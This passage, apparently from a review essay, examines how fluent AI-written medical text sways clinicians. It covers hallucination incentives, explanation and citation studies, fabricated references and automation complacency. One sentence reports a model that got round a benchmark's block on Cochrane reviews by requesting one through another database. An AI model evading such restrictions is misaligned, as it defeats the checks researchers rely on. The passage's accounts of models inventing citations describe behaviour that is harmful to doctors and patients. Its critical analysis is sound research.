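*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) explains that good prose used to take education and editing, so readers could treat polish as a rough sign that somebody competent had taken trouble. A language model writes true and false sentences with the same polish and almost none of that work. In the paper's experiment with 81 participants, fluent fabrications received an average rating of 6.28 and true text 5.78 when readers had no other signals to go on. The fabrications rated higher, though the difference was not statistically significant. Labelling text as AI-generated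 is a crude remedy, because such labels have also lowered belief in true headlines.

Part of the explanation for confident errors lies in how developers test models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a model to a student in a hard exam. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a probability p of being right. If it guesses, its expected score is p, which beats the zero it would get for admitting ignorance, however small p is. If a wrong answer cost c points, the expected score for guessing would be

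p − (1 − p)c

and guessing would pay only when p was greater than c / (1 + c). With a penalty of one point, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a penalty of nine points, it should wait for 90%, which seems nearer to what a doctor would want for the dose of a heart drug. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers should change the scoring of the main existing tests, because a few extra tests for hallucination won't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

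Human ratings also shape a model's training, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A plausible fabrication can therefore earn more reward than an admission of doubt. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that models also tend to add certainty when they rewrite scientific findings and radiology reports.

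A model may still contain information about how uncertain its answer is. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice questions. It also cites a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024) that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. The proof does not give an error rate for the questions doctors ask, nor does it prevent developers from training models to express the uncertainty they can estimate.

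AI text isn't always fluent or confident. *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025) compared explanations written by language models and by people, and found that the models' versions were harder to read and slightly less certain in their wording. But tone helps a doctor spot errors only if it changes when the content is wrong, and nothing in the training described above ensures that it will.

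With a colleague, the tone often does change. Suppose the surgeon had phoned a pharmacist about the heart failure drug. The pharmacist might have paused, said "usually, yes" and asked about the man's kidneys. From the pause, the surgeon would have realised that the question was harder than she thought, even before the pharmacist mentioned a reason. Psychologists have studied how people use such signs, and *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking* predicts that signs of deliberation or conflict will be less informative to people who themselves tend to consider only one answer. A hurried surgeon might also have missed the pharmacist's pause, but the AI tool's paragraph contained no such sign.

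### Moles, rashes and written explanations

The best-known medical evidence on persuasive AI text comes from a dermatology study of nearly 800 people, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Columbia DBMI describes the study in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, and the full preprint is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training looked at photographs of 12 skin spots and decided whether each was a harmless mole or a melanoma, which is a dangerous skin cancer. An image classifier also diagnosed each spot and was right about 10 of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four displays. One showed only the classifier's diagnosis and confidence. The other three each added either a heat map of the important regions, a set of similar images, or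 a written explanation by GPT-4V, a model from 2023. GPT-4V explained the classifier's diagnosis even when it was wrong.

The table gives the change in laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points, when they had the AI's help.

| Shown with the diagnosis | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence figure only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

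Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. They still helped overall because the AI was usually right. The net gain was (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.7 points, the largest of the four. If the same two effects held for a weaker classifier, the gain would disappear once its accuracy fell to about 61%.

Of the 21-point fall, 14.6 points also occurred when people saw a bare diagnosis with no prose, so the explanation accounts for roughly the remaining 6.5. Participants were right about 70% of the time on their own, so on average they had more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. The fall could therefore be larger than the rise even if people followed bad advice no more readily than good.

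Laypeople were also poor judges of the explanations. Three dermatologists rated each one for correctness and informativeness, and participants relied on written explanations even when the ratings were low. Few of the explanations described features that weren't in the picture. More often, they applied a real criterion to an unclear image, such as calling a harmless mole asymmetrical. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that people were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model had helped them.

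### Why the physicians' resistance is hard to interpret

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph, with up to three guesses. Without help, their first guess was right only 11.5% of the time. AI assistance added 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed. Xu interprets this to mean that experts check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced readers treat it as part of the evidence.

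That may well be true, but the accuracy figures are weak support for it. If a group is right 11.5% of the time, its accuracy can't fall by 21 points. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would have followed bad advice completely without changing her score.

The comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task, is better evidence. Xu and colleagues classed people as deferential if they were right only on images where the AI was right, and students were more often deferential than physicians. But this measure has a similar weakness, because each person saw only two or three images on which the AI was wrong. Someone who didn't recognise those diseases would also count as deferential.

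Written explanations helped the physicians least, adding 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the bare diagnosis, though that difference could be due to chance. Their one clear benefit was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. Physicians were more likely to defer to a written explanation if they saw it before making their own diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt given to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so a model with different instructions might have influenced everyone less.

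### Explanations that changed clinicians' minds

Other studies suggest that medical training gives only partial protection. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge chest X-rays with an AI that was right 70% of the time. The study was aimed at people trained to read such images who weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 cases: 20 with the AI's finding alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. Written explanations alone led to significant over-reliance. Adding the heat map reduced it, perhaps because readers could compare the words with a place on the image.

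Kayser and colleagues also had three radiologists rate how factually correct each explanation was, separately from whether the AI's finding was right. When the finding was wrong, a largely accurate explanation misled readers into agreeing with it. In one such case, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs and gave an explanation that the radiologists rated highly. The surgeon's paragraph also combined accurate details with an unsuitable recommendation, and each detail made the recommendation look better supported.

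*Deciphering Diagnoses* (2023) tested explanations written by a language model on medical professionals. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues in *AI Consilium* (2026), the explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they saw, but also contained substantial errors. Bokov and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure persuasiveness and correctness separately.

Explanations can also help. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone, and the improvement didn't depend on their experience. In a related study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations that combined text with marked regions of the image raised dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system.

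These dermatologists were working in their own specialty, while Kayser's readers were non-specialists reading X-rays. The contrast fits Xu's account of expertise, although the tools and tasks also differed. It also suggests more concern about doctors who ask AI about subjects outside their own field, since they are more like Kayser's readers.

### An experiment on polish alone

None of these studies shows that good writing itself persuades doctors. Most vary whether the advice is correct or whether it comes with an explanation. But an explanation adds reasons as well as fluent sentences, and a sensible reader should give reasons some weight. Kayser and colleagues mention a study that comes closer because it varied how assertive the AI's suggestions were (Calisto and colleagues, 2023), but assertive writing isn't necessarily polished.

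To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers could take a set of AI answers to clinical questions, half of them containing a serious error, and prepare two versions of each. The polished version would read like the output of a current model. The plain version would make the same claims in the same order, with the same doses, hedges and citations, but in clumsy sentences. Because rewriting can easily change how certain a claim sounds, independent physicians would first have to confirm that the two versions matched in content. Each participating physician would then see one randomly chosen version of every answer and decide whether to act on it. The researchers would record her decision, confidence and response time, and whether she opened a source.

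Such a trial would need about 120 physicians, not many more than the 101 who tested GPT-5.4, if each judged six wrong answers, three in each version. This estimate assumes that physicians accept 30% of wrong answers in the plain version and 40% in the polished one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the trial would need about 350 decisions on wrong answers in each version. The exact number of physicians would depend on how similar each physician's own decisions were.

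The effect of polished writing on right answers matters as much as its effect on wrong ones. If polish made physicians accept more of both, whether patients benefited would depend on how often the tool was right. If it made physicians accept more wrong answers but no more right ones, it would be hiding errors, and hospitals would have good reason to ask for plainer output. If it changed neither, hospitals could leave the style alone and concentrate on whether the answer includes what the physician needs to know.

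## Checking a generated summary against its sources

A generated synthesis is a summary of research, or of a patient's record, written by a language model. Its style is little guide to whether it is right, so a doctor has to compare it with the papers or the record behind it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* divides this comparison into three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation and what she plans to do. The surgeon's paragraph about the heart failure drug would have passed the first two checks, but it failed the third because the trials had excluded patients like hers.

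### References that don't exist

Language models without a search tool still invent many references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it. They searched four bibliographic indexes for every title the models gave. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% contained a title that matched no paper. Among the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, but it declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses. It invented 21.3% of the references it did give.

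This test may have been harder than ordinary use. In 50 of the passages, the reference that the researchers removed was itself fabricated, so a suitable real paper may not always exist. The rates also can't be compared directly with older ones to show a trend. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 fabricated 18% of its references, but that study covered 42 topics from many disciplines.

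A real title can also come with wrong details. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier in 75.8% of its responses, but only 48.1% of responses also had the right journal, year and authors. When models got the authors wrong, they typically gave the right first author and made up the others. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue in heart disease, but the identifier it gave led to a paper on orthodontics.

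Searching a database largely stops AI tools from inventing citations, as Lotan and colleagues' check of OpenEvidence showed. *DeepER-Med* (2026) presents a research tool whose answers experts rated highly accurate in 77 of 100 cases, compared with 69 for its best competitor. It also reports that some competing tools still fabricated citations. A doctor can catch most invented citations by typing the title into PubMed, the main index of medical papers.

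### Real papers that don't support the claim

It takes longer to find out that a real paper doesn't support the claim the summary cites it for. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, checked 58,000 pairs of statements and sources from seven models. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

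Newer models can quote their sources accurately, but the quotations often support only part of the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave 14 models sections of four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes and asked them 222 questions. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 75.6% of its claims, and the best result was 78.3%, from the smaller GPT-5 mini.

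In one example, Claude Opus 5 advised telling a pregnant woman about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the 12th week to lower her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The supporting quotation covered the drug, dose and purpose but not the 12th week, so a doctor checking it would have had to look elsewhere for when to start.

Usually the evidence existed but the model had not shown it to the reader, so the low figure doesn't mean that 63% of the claims were wrong. When Zhang and colleagues had another model search the guideline sections for the missing support, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Across all 14 models, the quotations contradicted only two of 7,049 claims. A language model judged support, but its judgements agreed well with the annotations of two of the researchers (Cohen's kappa 0.86 and 0.81).

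Summaries of single trials have a similar weakness. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the most common fault in all three models' summaries. Adding a retrieval system built on PubMed data raised an automatic score for faithfulness by just 0.013.

### Findings stretched beyond the patients studied

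Trials test particular doses in particular people for a limited time, and a summary can omit these limits even when all its numbers are correct. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They classed a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category of people without a number or limit, reported a result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

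One example concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The trial found that dulaglutide, given once a week at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. The summary generated by Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. This omits the doses and the 26-week period, and adds a claim about safety.

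Experts had already summarised the 100 full articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. Peters and Chin-Yee compared these summaries with ones by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The odds that a summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The abstract's phrase "nearly five times more likely" is easy to misread, because odds are not probabilities. If 40% of the expert summaries had contained such a conclusion, the odds would be 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 3.23, which correspond to a probability of 76%. The models' summaries would then be about 1.9 times as likely to contain one, which is still a large difference.

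Instructing a model not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds that its summary would contain a generalised conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such a conclusion. ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them contained one in 65 cases with a plain request and in 80 with the accuracy instruction, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the instruction reduced the number from 31 to 24. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. A doctor still shouldn't assume that adding "be accurate" to a prompt will prevent generalised conclusions.

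The measure is also strict. It counts a change from "was associated with" in a trial report to "is associated with" in the summary as a generalisation, though few doctors would treat a patient differently because of it. Peters and Chin-Yee measured how far the summaries departed from the texts. They didn't judge whether other evidence justified the broader conclusions, and they accept that it sometimes would, so their results don't show how often the summaries were wrong.

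Zhang and colleagues' newer results are more reassuring on this point. Their counts for all 14 models add up to 7,049 cases. In 115 of these (1.6%), the model's claim extended a recommendation to a wider group of patients than the quotation did. In another 293 (4.2%), it made the recommendation stronger, for instance by changing "should" to "must". These are the closest recent estimates of how often summaries widen the patient group or drop uncertainty. They probably understate both problems in ordinary summaries, because the models were given the guideline text and had to quote it. Guidelines also already state their advice in general terms, whereas trial reports have to be summarised with more care.

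### Old sources, wrong numbers and missing studies

A claim can match its source and still be out of date. Zhang and colleagues' four guidelines included one from 2019 on preventing heart disease and one from 2026 on cholesterol. A model could quote the 2019 guideline word for word on a point that the 2026 one had changed, and the claim would count as fully supported. The researchers name outdated sources as a risk but didn't measure how often they cause errors. A tool may also go on citing a trial that a journal has retracted for unreliable data, because the copy in the tool's database may carry no retraction notice.

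Patients' records also contain outdated facts. Suppose a cardiologist cuts a patient's dose of a heart drug from 5 mg to 2.5 mg. Six earlier letters in the record give the dose as 5 mg, and so does the AI's summary. The summary matches genuine letters but gives the wrong current dose. A summary of research can also copy a number correctly but misstate its meaning. A hazard ratio of 0.75 in a trial means that the rate of events was about 25% lower with treatment, so a summary that reports "a 75% reduction" makes the benefit look three times as large.

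Missing studies are the hardest fault to find, because nothing in the summary points to them. Jung, Viana Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, used a benchmark of 9,214 questions to test whether AI could reach the conclusions of Cochrane reviews, systematic reviews that doctors widely regard as the most reliable summaries of evidence. They broke the AI and Cochrane conclusions into single facts. Precision measures how many of the AI's facts the Cochrane review supports, with a penalty for contradictions, and recall measures how many of the Cochrane conclusion's facts the AI included. The F1 score combines the two using the same formula as NOHARM.

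The researchers blocked the Cochrane reviews and anything published after them so that the AI couldn't look up the answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro once got round the block by using an identifier memorised in training to request a review from another database, and the researchers then blocked that route too. OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored highest of the eight systems tested with the block in place, with an F1 of 0.337. Consumer tools including OpenEvidence and Google's AI Overview scored between 0.361 and 0.522, even though they could find the Cochrane reviews online. Their conclusions were often incomplete and sometimes contradicted the review.

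A true statement lowers the F1 score if it doesn't appear in the Cochrane review, so a score of 0.337 doesn't mean that two-thirds of what the AI wrote was false. Two medical experts agreed on 83% of the judgements about recall but only 69% of those about precision. The results are better evidence that the tools leave things out than that they make things up. This fits NOHARM, in which most of the severe errors were omissions.

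Doctors' preferences among tools don't measure any of these errors. In Feng and colleagues' blinded comparison, 149 doctors rated OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Its largest lead was for source quality, where its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 38.8 percentage points. The doctors in this main analysis saw the answers without citations, though results were similar for doctors who saw them. Doctors who rated the same pair of answers agreed little more than chance would produce on which was easier to verify (weighted kappa 0.09). OpenEvidence supplied the questions and ran the surveys.

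### A procedure for checking

Researchers evaluate the faithfulness of AI text by breaking it into single statements and comparing each with a reference text, a method that *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* builds the same idea into a question-answering tool, because existing methods didn't validate and correct each claim in a long answer. A doctor or researcher can do it by hand, in this order:

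1. Split the text into separate claims. A single sentence may contain a drug, a dose, a group of patients and the size of a benefit.
2. Mark the claims that would change the decision if they were wrong.
3. Open the source of each marked claim, find the relevant passage, and look for a retraction notice or a newer version.
4. Compare the patients, the outcome and the size of the effect with what the summary claims.
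5. Search for what is missing, such as harms, contrary trials and studies of patients more like this one.

Marking the important claims makes checking practical. The models in Zhang and colleagues' test wrote about two or three sentences with clinical claims in each answer, so even a busy doctor can usually find the one or two that matter. If the surgeon had marked "start at the usual dose", she would have needed to open only one of the three trials to find that it had excluded patients like hers.

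A tool that displays accurate quotations is worth having because it would speed up the third step, but it can't replace the fifth. A doctor can't find a trial the tool missed by reading quotations from the trials it retrieved, so she has to run a separate search, preferably with words likely to find unfavourable results, such as the drug's name with "harm", "no benefit" or "kidney failure". For a patient's record, the equivalent is to check the current medication list, the allergies and the latest test results, and to ask the patient what has changed.

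### "Cuts strokes by 25%"

In an invented example, a doctor asks an AI tool about a blood pressure drug for a woman of 84. The tool answers, "It cuts strokes by 25% in older adults and is well tolerated." This sentence contains three claims: the size of the benefit, the people who get it, and the lack of side effects. Any of them could change the treatment decision, so the doctor opens the trial.

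The trial enrolled 10,000 people aged 50 to 75 and followed them for five years. Of the 5,000 who took a placebo, 200 had a stroke (4%). Of the 5,000 who took the drug, 150 did (3%). She can describe this result in several ways:

relative risk = 3% / 4% = 0.75, which is a 25% relative reduction

absolute reduction = 4% − 3% = 1 percentage point

number needed to treat = 1 / 0.01 = 100

The 25% is correct, but a patient who hears it may well imagine a larger benefit. Doctors would have to treat 100 people for five years to prevent one stroke. Of the other 99, 96 would not have had a stroke even without the drug, and three would have one despite taking it.

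The summary also left out the uncertainty. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from these numbers are about 8% to 39% for the relative reduction and about 58 to 357 for the number needed to treat.

The trial enrolled nobody over 75, so it provides no direct evidence about a woman of 84. Even if the 25% reduction in risk held for everyone, the absolute benefit would depend on each person's risk. For someone with a 0.4% chance of a stroke in five years, it would be 0.1 percentage points, and doctors would have to treat 1,000 such people to prevent one stroke. For someone with a 20% chance, it would be five points, and they would have to treat 20. The woman's risk is probably higher than the trial average, so the drug might help her more than it helped the participants. It might also make her dizzy and cause a fall, and the trial's reassuring figures on side effects come from younger people.

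Finally, the doctor searches for trials in people over 80. She finds one with 2,000 patients, in which 6% of each group had a stroke and falls were more common among those taking the drug. The drug may still prevent strokes at that age, because with 60 strokes in each group, the confidence interval for the relative risk runs from about 0.71 to 1.41, which includes a 25% reduction.

An accurate summary would have been: "Among people aged 50 to 75, five years of treatment reduced strokes from 4% to 3%. A smaller trial in people over 80 found no difference but could not exclude one, and more people fell." This takes a few seconds longer to read, but it might lead the doctor to ask the woman whether she has fallen recently.

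### The CORA study

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied whether doctors benefit from seeing an AI's sources, which is a separate question from whether the sources are good. They used a dermatology tool called CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), which searches guidelines and a textbook, answers the question and displays the passages it cites. They chose Llama-4 Scout to write the answers because a clinic can run it on its own computers, although stronger models were available. With the same retrieval system, GPT-5 answered 93.0% of the benchmark questions correctly.

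The 46 participants were physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Three were still in specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions. For each question, the physicians first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. Finally, they could keep or change their own answer.

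Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The table shows what happened to the 736 decisions.

| | Right after seeing CORA | Wrong after seeing CORA |
|---|---|---|
| **Right alone** | 498 | 23 |
| **Wrong alone** | 110 | 105 |

The physicians changed 110 of their answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, a net gain of 87 right answers, or 11.8 percentage points. The study's other counts imply that CORA's answer was right in 644 of the decisions (87.5%). As in the invented example of 100 patients, the physicians would have scored higher by always accepting CORA's answer. They would have reached 94.0% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or CORA had it.

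Accuracy alone doesn't show how well people choose between their own answer and the AI's. The study therefore used two rates from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues, both limited to cases in which exactly one of the two was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right. It is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer:

RAIR = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

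Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong. It is the share in which the person kept the right answer:

RSR = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

Someone who always deferred to the AI would have a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who always ignored it would have the reverse. The physicians were far from both extremes, but they still missed about a third of CORA's corrections and gave up about a third of the correct answers that CORA contradicted.

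Those abandoned answers number 17 (48 − 31). In the other six of the 23 harmful changes, CORA's answer had matched the physician's correct one, but she changed hers anyway, perhaps because one of the passages seemed to support a different answer.

Both rates looked very different once Chanda and colleagues separated the decisions by whether the physician had judged at least one citation supportive.

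| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician wrong, CORA right:** switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| **Physician right, CORA wrong:** kept her own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians resisted a wrong answer 92% of the time when they saw no support for it, but only 34.8% of the time when they thought a citation supported it, abandoning a right answer in 15 of 23 such cases.

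These percentages are based on only 25 and 23 decisions, with confidence intervals of 79.2% to 100% and 17.2% to 52.6%. If three more physicians in the smaller group had kept their answers, the 34.8% would have been 47.8%. The difference between the groups is too large to be explained by chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

The comparison is also observational, because nobody randomly assigned good and bad citations to the answers. The physicians rated the passages after seeing what CORA had chosen. A physician who already doubted her own answer may have been readier both to see support in a passage and to switch, in which case her doubt would explain the switch better than the citation. Chanda and colleagues cite some experimental evidence that citations influence people, a study by Ding and colleagues (2025) in which citations raised trust in AI answers even when the researchers picked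 them at random. But the participants weren't physicians, and they reported their trust without making a medical decision. A better test would give physicians right and wrong answers, some without citations and others with citations that support the answer, merely match its topic or contradict it.

The physicians had good reason to rely on the citations. Of the 144 cases in which exactly one side was right and the physician saw support for CORA's answer, CORA was right in 121 (84%), so someone who knew only that would do well to switch to CORA's answer. Even without a supportive citation, CORA was right in 50 of 75 such cases, so the physicians were arguably too reluctant to switch in those cases.

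The physicians had difficulty because a passage can be about the right disease and the right drug without showing that the answer is right. They also couldn't see the names of the guidelines and textbook, and they were told not to consult anything else, so they could judge whether a passage seemed to fit but couldn't search for a contrary one. In practice a doctor can search for one, and she can also ask whether the passage rules out her own first answer as well as agreeing with the AI's. A passage saying that a cream works for a certain rash doesn't show that the tablet she had in mind works less well. The study didn't test whether asking this question helps.

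No group of physicians saw CORA's answers without citations, and no group reconsidered their own answers without help, so some of the 11.8-point gain in accuracy may come from taking a second look. The researchers also drew the questions from the 45.5% of their dermatology set for which CORA had rated its retrieved passages as sufficient. For an unusual patient, the tool may retrieve much weaker evidence.

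### When nobody on the review team has read the studies

Researchers publish their summaries for others to use, whereas doctors usually check a summary for one patient. A team led by Maxim Topaz searched 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to work that doesn't exist, and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The share of papers with at least one such reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

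Fake references are still rare. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports 4,046 among 97.1 million references, or about one in 24,000. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were fake. But publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, and some of the fake references already appear in systematic reviews. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* adds that the rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. The rise coincides with the spread of AI writing tools, although Topaz's team doesn't rule out other causes, such as paper mills (businesses that sell fake research).

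*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) gives a far higher figure, an estimated 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone. That audit covered many fields besides medicine and several collections of papers, including preprints that no journal had reviewed. Invented citations were especially common among small teams and authors early in their careers, but experience doesn't always prevent them. Topaz told CBS News, in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, that an AI app he was using to polish his own paper had inserted a fake reference. The reference passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

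Software can catch most invented references by looking up every title, and journals could do this before publication. Software can't so easily replace what a team learns by reading the studies. A systematic review sets out to find all the research on a question, judge its quality and explain why the results differ. Someone who reads a whole trial report might notice that a third of the patients dropped out, that the control group received unusually poor care, or that the researchers changed their main outcome halfway through. A summary of the abstract will often contain none of this. Unless someone on the team has read the full report, the team won't know to ask whether the trial belongs in the review.

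Readers also notice when two papers describe the same patients. Researchers often publish several papers on one large trial, starting with the main result and later adding analyses of subgroups or longer follow-up. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that language models give such papers too much weight as separate evidence and, as its title says, recognising the connection isn't enough to prevent this. The test covered 14 selected groups of related publications, so it doesn't show how common the error is in real reviews.

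The invented stroke trial, with a relative risk of 0.75 and a confidence interval from 0.61 to 0.92, shows how much harm this could do. A meta-analysis combines the results of several trials and gives more weight to the more precise ones. If a team entered the trial twice, as though two separate groups of 10,000 people had taken part, the standard error would shrink by a factor of √2. The relative risk would still be 0.75, but the interval would narrow to between 0.65 and 0.87, so the drug would look better established even though no more patients had been treated.

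A team that delegates data extraction can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample. If people compare 60 extracted numbers with the original papers and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 5% (the upper 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked). In a review with 1,000 extracted numbers, that still allows for up to 50 errors, so the team should also check every number that strongly affects the conclusion.

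Reviews contained errors even when people did all the work. Topaz and colleagues note that reference errors were already common in peer-reviewed papers, and tired people also miscopy numbers and overlook duplicate publications. AI may also find relevant studies that a small team would have missed. It would be sensible to let AI search, screen abstracts and make a first extraction of the data, while at least two team members read in full every study that could change the conclusion. That means every trial in a review of eight, while in a review of 200 the team might start with the largest trials and those whose results disagree with the rest. Those readers could then answer a doctor's questions about the trials, such as whether they included anyone with failing kidneys.

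## Staying watchful over a tool that is usually right

A procedure for checking AI answers helps only if doctors keep following it. A doctor who has checked the sources behind 200 answers and found no errors has little reason to expect one in the next answer. Engineers and psychologists met this problem decades ago in factories and aircraft, where automatic systems took over the work and people were left to monitor them.

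### Bainbridge's control rooms

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants run by computers and monitored by human operators. Designers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people whatever they can't work out how to automate. That usually includes watching the automatic system for failures. Experiments from the 1940s and 1950s had shown that even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect failures instead, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a written log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

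A more serious problem, Bainbridge thought, is that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't follow its decisions and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

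That is too strong for most medical questions, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. The surgeon in the invented consultation might never have found the three heart failure trials herself, but she could have read their exclusion criteria in a few minutes. Checking still takes effort, though. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

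Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems "should fail obviously". In many systems, however, the controller compensated for a growing fault, so the operator saw steady readings until the fault was too large to control.

### Four gauges and an imperfect computer

Bainbridge was arguing from experience and earlier studies. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, measured how well people catch an automatic system's failures. They gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation with three tasks. Participants did two by hand, keeping a target centred with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks, while a computer handled the third, which was to watch four gauges for faults and correct them.

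Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. When the computer missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press a key. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the computer wasn't completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

For some participants the computer's reliability stayed constant, at 14 of the 16 faults caught in every block (87.5%) for half of them and nine (56.25%) for the other half. For the remaining participants it alternated between these two levels from block to block. From the second block onwards, people with the changing computer caught significantly more of the faults it missed, and after the fourth block they caught more than 80%. The detection rate of people with the constant computer stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched off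 the automatic monitoring. The constant group then improved but never caught up.

In the constant group, people whose computer caught 87.5% of faults did no worse than those whose computer caught 56.25%, although later writers often cite this work as showing that people watch a more reliable system less. The constant group seems to have become less watchful because the computer's performance never varied. The study had only 24 people in four versions of the task, so it could easily have missed a real effect of reliability. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes other research in which people did catch more failures when a system was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

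In a journal paper on the same programme, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported that people who only had to watch the gauges caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the computer was. So participants could spot the faults, and missed them only when they also had to track a target and pump fuel.

### Missed failures in the cockpit

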